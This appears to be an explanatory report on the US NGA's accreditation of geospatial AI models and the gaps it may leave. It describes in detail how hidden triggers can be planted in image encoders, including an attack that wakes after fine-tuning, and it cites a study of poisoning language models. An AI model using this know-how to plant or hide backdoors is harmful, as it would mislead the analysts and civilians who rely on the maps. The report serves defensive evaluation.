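The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military and intelligence services. Since 2024 it has also vetted models that do this work, through a programme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Public accounts of AGAIM describe its aims and broad scope but don't list the tests a model has to pass.

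### From a pilot to a 90-day process

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced the pilot on 30 August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he told reporters that the United States might have to apologise for acting on a wrong identification. The pilot covered both conventional computer vision and generative AI, and he hoped it would lead to common standards across the Defense Department. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reports his simpler explanation, that everyone who works on the agency's code should know it is "staying principled".

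A few days later, NGA (2024) wrote that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Here "robustness" describes the developer's procedures, not the model's resistance to attack. An assessor could meet this description by checking how the developer chose the training images and ran the tests, without attacking the model. However, DefenseScoop describes the aim as assessing the robustness of the models themselves, so it is unclear whether accreditation includes testing them against attacks. NGA also started a training course for people who write or use such models, which ends with them signing a pledge to do so responsibly.

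Whitworth (2025) announced the first two model accreditations in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. NGA Maven, the agency's system for finding objects in images and video, used one of the models, and another intelligence organisation had developed the other. NGA had also set criteria for a model card, a standard document that typically describes a model's purpose, data and performance. Whitworth promised a quick, repeatable process, less burdensome than an authority to operate, the formal approval a government computer system needs before use. Maven had 20,000 active users at the time, so a fault in one of its models could affect many decisions.

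By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to submit computer vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that firms with accredited models could have an advantage when competing for government contracts, because the government would consider the models vetted for operational use.

NGA lists the programme among the responsibilities of its Chief AI Officer. It has also created a post for a director of AI standards. According to ExecutiveGov, the director will make sure that AI development follows US values and rules of engagement. The table lists what is known from these accounts and what remains unclear.

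| Question | Public answer | Not public, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What does NGA assess? | Development methods, test procedures, accuracy, reliability and security compliance | Detailed criteria, test images and pass marks |
| Who is responsible? | NGA, under its Chief AI Officer | Whether a separate team assesses the models NGA itself uses |
| What does accreditation allow? | A possible advantage in winning contracts | Whether the military may use a model without it |
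| How many models have passed? | Two by May 2025 | Their names, and how many have passed since |
| Does it survive retraining? | No answer | Whether a changed model needs a new assessment |
| Does NGA test crafted inputs? | No answer | Whether it does so without announcing it |

The 2024 notice does not mention adversarial examples, patches or hidden triggers. Neither does the agency's overview of its AI work, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, or Whitworth's description of accreditation in his 2025 speech. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* lists security compliance as a criterion, which might include tests with crafted inputs or only the usual checks on software and access.

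NGA may well run such tests in secret, since it already keeps some related work from the public. Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*, reports that the agency asked companies about future analysis tools in July 2026 but posted the full request only on a classified website. Camden connects this work to accreditation. NGA has good reasons to hide a model's particular weaknesses. Its need to hide the types of attack and perturbation budgets it tests is less clear, because a sound defence doesn't depend on keeping them secret.

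### What a good test score leaves out

A model with a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, works normally until the attacker's pattern appears in an image. If a share q of the test images contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) · A(clean) + q · A(triggered)

An ordinary test includes no images with the trigger (q = 0), so the score is the clean accuracy. Even if one test image in 1,000 happened to contain the trigger, the measured accuracy of a model that scores 89% on clean images and 10% on images with the trigger would fall by only 0.08 points.

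Trying patterns at random is no better. A square of 4 x 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, so even with only two brightness levels for each, there would be 2⁴⁸ possible patterns, or about 280 trillion. A million random guesses would have about one chance in 280 million of including the right one.

That is why an assessor needs to know how the developer made the model, including where the encoder's weights came from, who could have changed them, and who collected and labelled the images. Good records reduce the number of people who could have planted a trigger and make a later investigation easier, though they can't prove that a model has no trigger. NGA can't avoid the problem by building everything itself. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, told the 2026 GEOINT Symposium that the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch.

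*Eroding Trust in Aerial Imagery* had studied hidden triggers in models for overhead images by 2023. INSS, an Israeli research institute, counts tampered pretrained models as a form of data poisoning, alongside altered training images and reference data. It points out that the people affected may never see the original manipulation, only the output of the compromised system.

A very large training set may not offer much protection either. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of any size tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the same number may not apply to satellite images. But the result is a reason to test whether the size of an archive like Prithvi's makes poisoning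 harder.

### A trigger that fine-tuning wakes

Full fine-tuning defeated most of the perturbations that Pulfer and colleagues computed on public encoders, and it sometimes removes a hidden trigger too. The success rate of one older backdoor fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit fine-tuning. The attacker publishes a tampered encoder in which the trigger has little effect until a user fine-tunes the whole encoder on clean images. The attacker never touches the user's data or training process, but does have to guess the user's task well enough to collect a small set of similar images. The paper doesn't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

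In one experiment, the attacker used RESISC, the 45-class collection of aerial scenes that the FogFool study called NWPU. The user fine-tuned on a different collection, UCM. Both have a parking lot class, and the attacker wanted the model to report a parking lot whenever the trigger was present. The table compares the new attack with three older ones on a ResNet-50 encoder after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | All triggered images labelled "parking lot" | Other scenes switched to "parking lot" |
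|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| FAB | 86.9% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Hibernated | 89.5% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| Latent | 87.8% | 5.4% | 0.1% |

The last column measures success better, because the column before it includes real parking lots. UCM has 21 classes, so about one image in 21 should be labeled a parking lot anyway, which accounts for nearly all of Latent's 5.4%.

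A tester would have little reason to suspect a model with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The ordinary ResNet and VGG classifiers in the neuron-manipulation study scored 91% to 95% on the same collection, but they were trained differently.

CLIP was harder to attack than ResNet-50. On UCM, the new attack beat the best older one by 48 points with CLIP and by 70 with ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features shift more during fine-tuning. Across their main experiments, which also included house numbers and tissue images, fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate by 57 points on average.

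They also tested seven defences. Some reconstruct a possible trigger by searching for a pattern that has a suspiciously strong effect on the model. Others remove neurons that clean images never activate, or retrain the encoder to imitate a clean one. Six either failed to remove the trigger reliably or substantially reduced accuracy, and in some cases the trigger came back after more fine-tuning on clean data. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, found the trigger and repaired the model, but it works only on CLIP models.

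The encoders included DINOv2, CLIP and ResNets, but none was a geospatial foundation model. The task was labelling whole scenes, so the results are only indirect evidence about a flood map built on Prithvi. The trigger was a digital pattern added to the pixel values, so an attacker would need access first to the published weights and later to the image file. GeoChat's developers kept its encoder frozen, which might leave such a trigger inactive, but a user who fine-tunes all of Prithvi does not have this protection.

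The timing of an accreditation test matters as much as its content. An assessor might find nothing wrong with the published encoder, even using the right trigger, so the finished model needs a separate test.

Whitworth also described a tool called GAMBLER that lets troops train new imagery models in the field within hours or days, which is too fast for a 90-day assessment to keep up with. If troops fine-tuned an encoder from an accredited model, its behaviour could change after NGA had approved it. The agency could at least require them to start from encoders whose origin it had checked, and run a short set of tests after each round of training.

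### Attacks on military AI and its data

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office, looks beyond single models and examines how attacks on military AI affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. RAND argues that most research on the strategic effects of military AI considers systems that work well, so proposals for governing it rarely cover what happens when an enemy disrupts or manipulates them. The study recommends measures to make such attacks less likely and less harmful.

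Attribution could be particularly difficult with imagery. If a model misses an aircraft, the cause might be an attack, haze or an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need the original image file and the exact model weights in use at the time to tell these causes apart, and even proof of tampering might not reveal who did it.

In a 2022 study, also for RAND, Zhang and colleagues judged that many attacks designed to hide objects were impractical. That doesn't contradict the newer study, which is about what would happen if an attack of any kind succeeded, including one on critical infrastructure.

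The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. However, interference can do more harm once commanders depend on these systems.

That is convincing for tampered weights, which resemble other software containing malicious code, but less so for adversarial examples. These exploit what a model has learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

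In *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article published in November, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) focus mainly on data. They expect that as militaries adopt and come to rely on AI systems that support decisions, their enemies will attack the data used to train and run those systems. One such system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military has used for targeting in the Iran conflict.

In an article excerpted by Homeland Security News Wire, Bresnick and Probasco write that combining military intelligence with commercial and public data makes a system more useful but also more exposed. They illustrate the risk of mixing sources with a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They don't present the incident as the result of an attack. They also warn that poisoned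 data can harm people the attacker never meant to target. Poisoning public satellite archives could have this effect, because the archives supply training images for civilian flood and crop maps as well as for military models.

### Red-teaming AI in the field

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER for red-teaming military AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) describes a gap in military AI research that also exists in geospatial research. Much of the work on military AI has addressed natural changes in the data, such as those in a fast-moving environment, although researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model. The description also covers the risk of poisoned training data.

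Accreditation, like a benchmark, applies the same criteria to every model, whereas a red team can follow one system from the camera to the analyst's screen and look for a weak image server or an unverified encoder. The team could also repeat this search after the operators retrain the model.

NGA could fit some crafted-input tests into its 90 days with little computing, since the white-box test proposed earlier for change detectors would take only hours. Finding people who can design an adaptive attack for each defended model would probably be harder.
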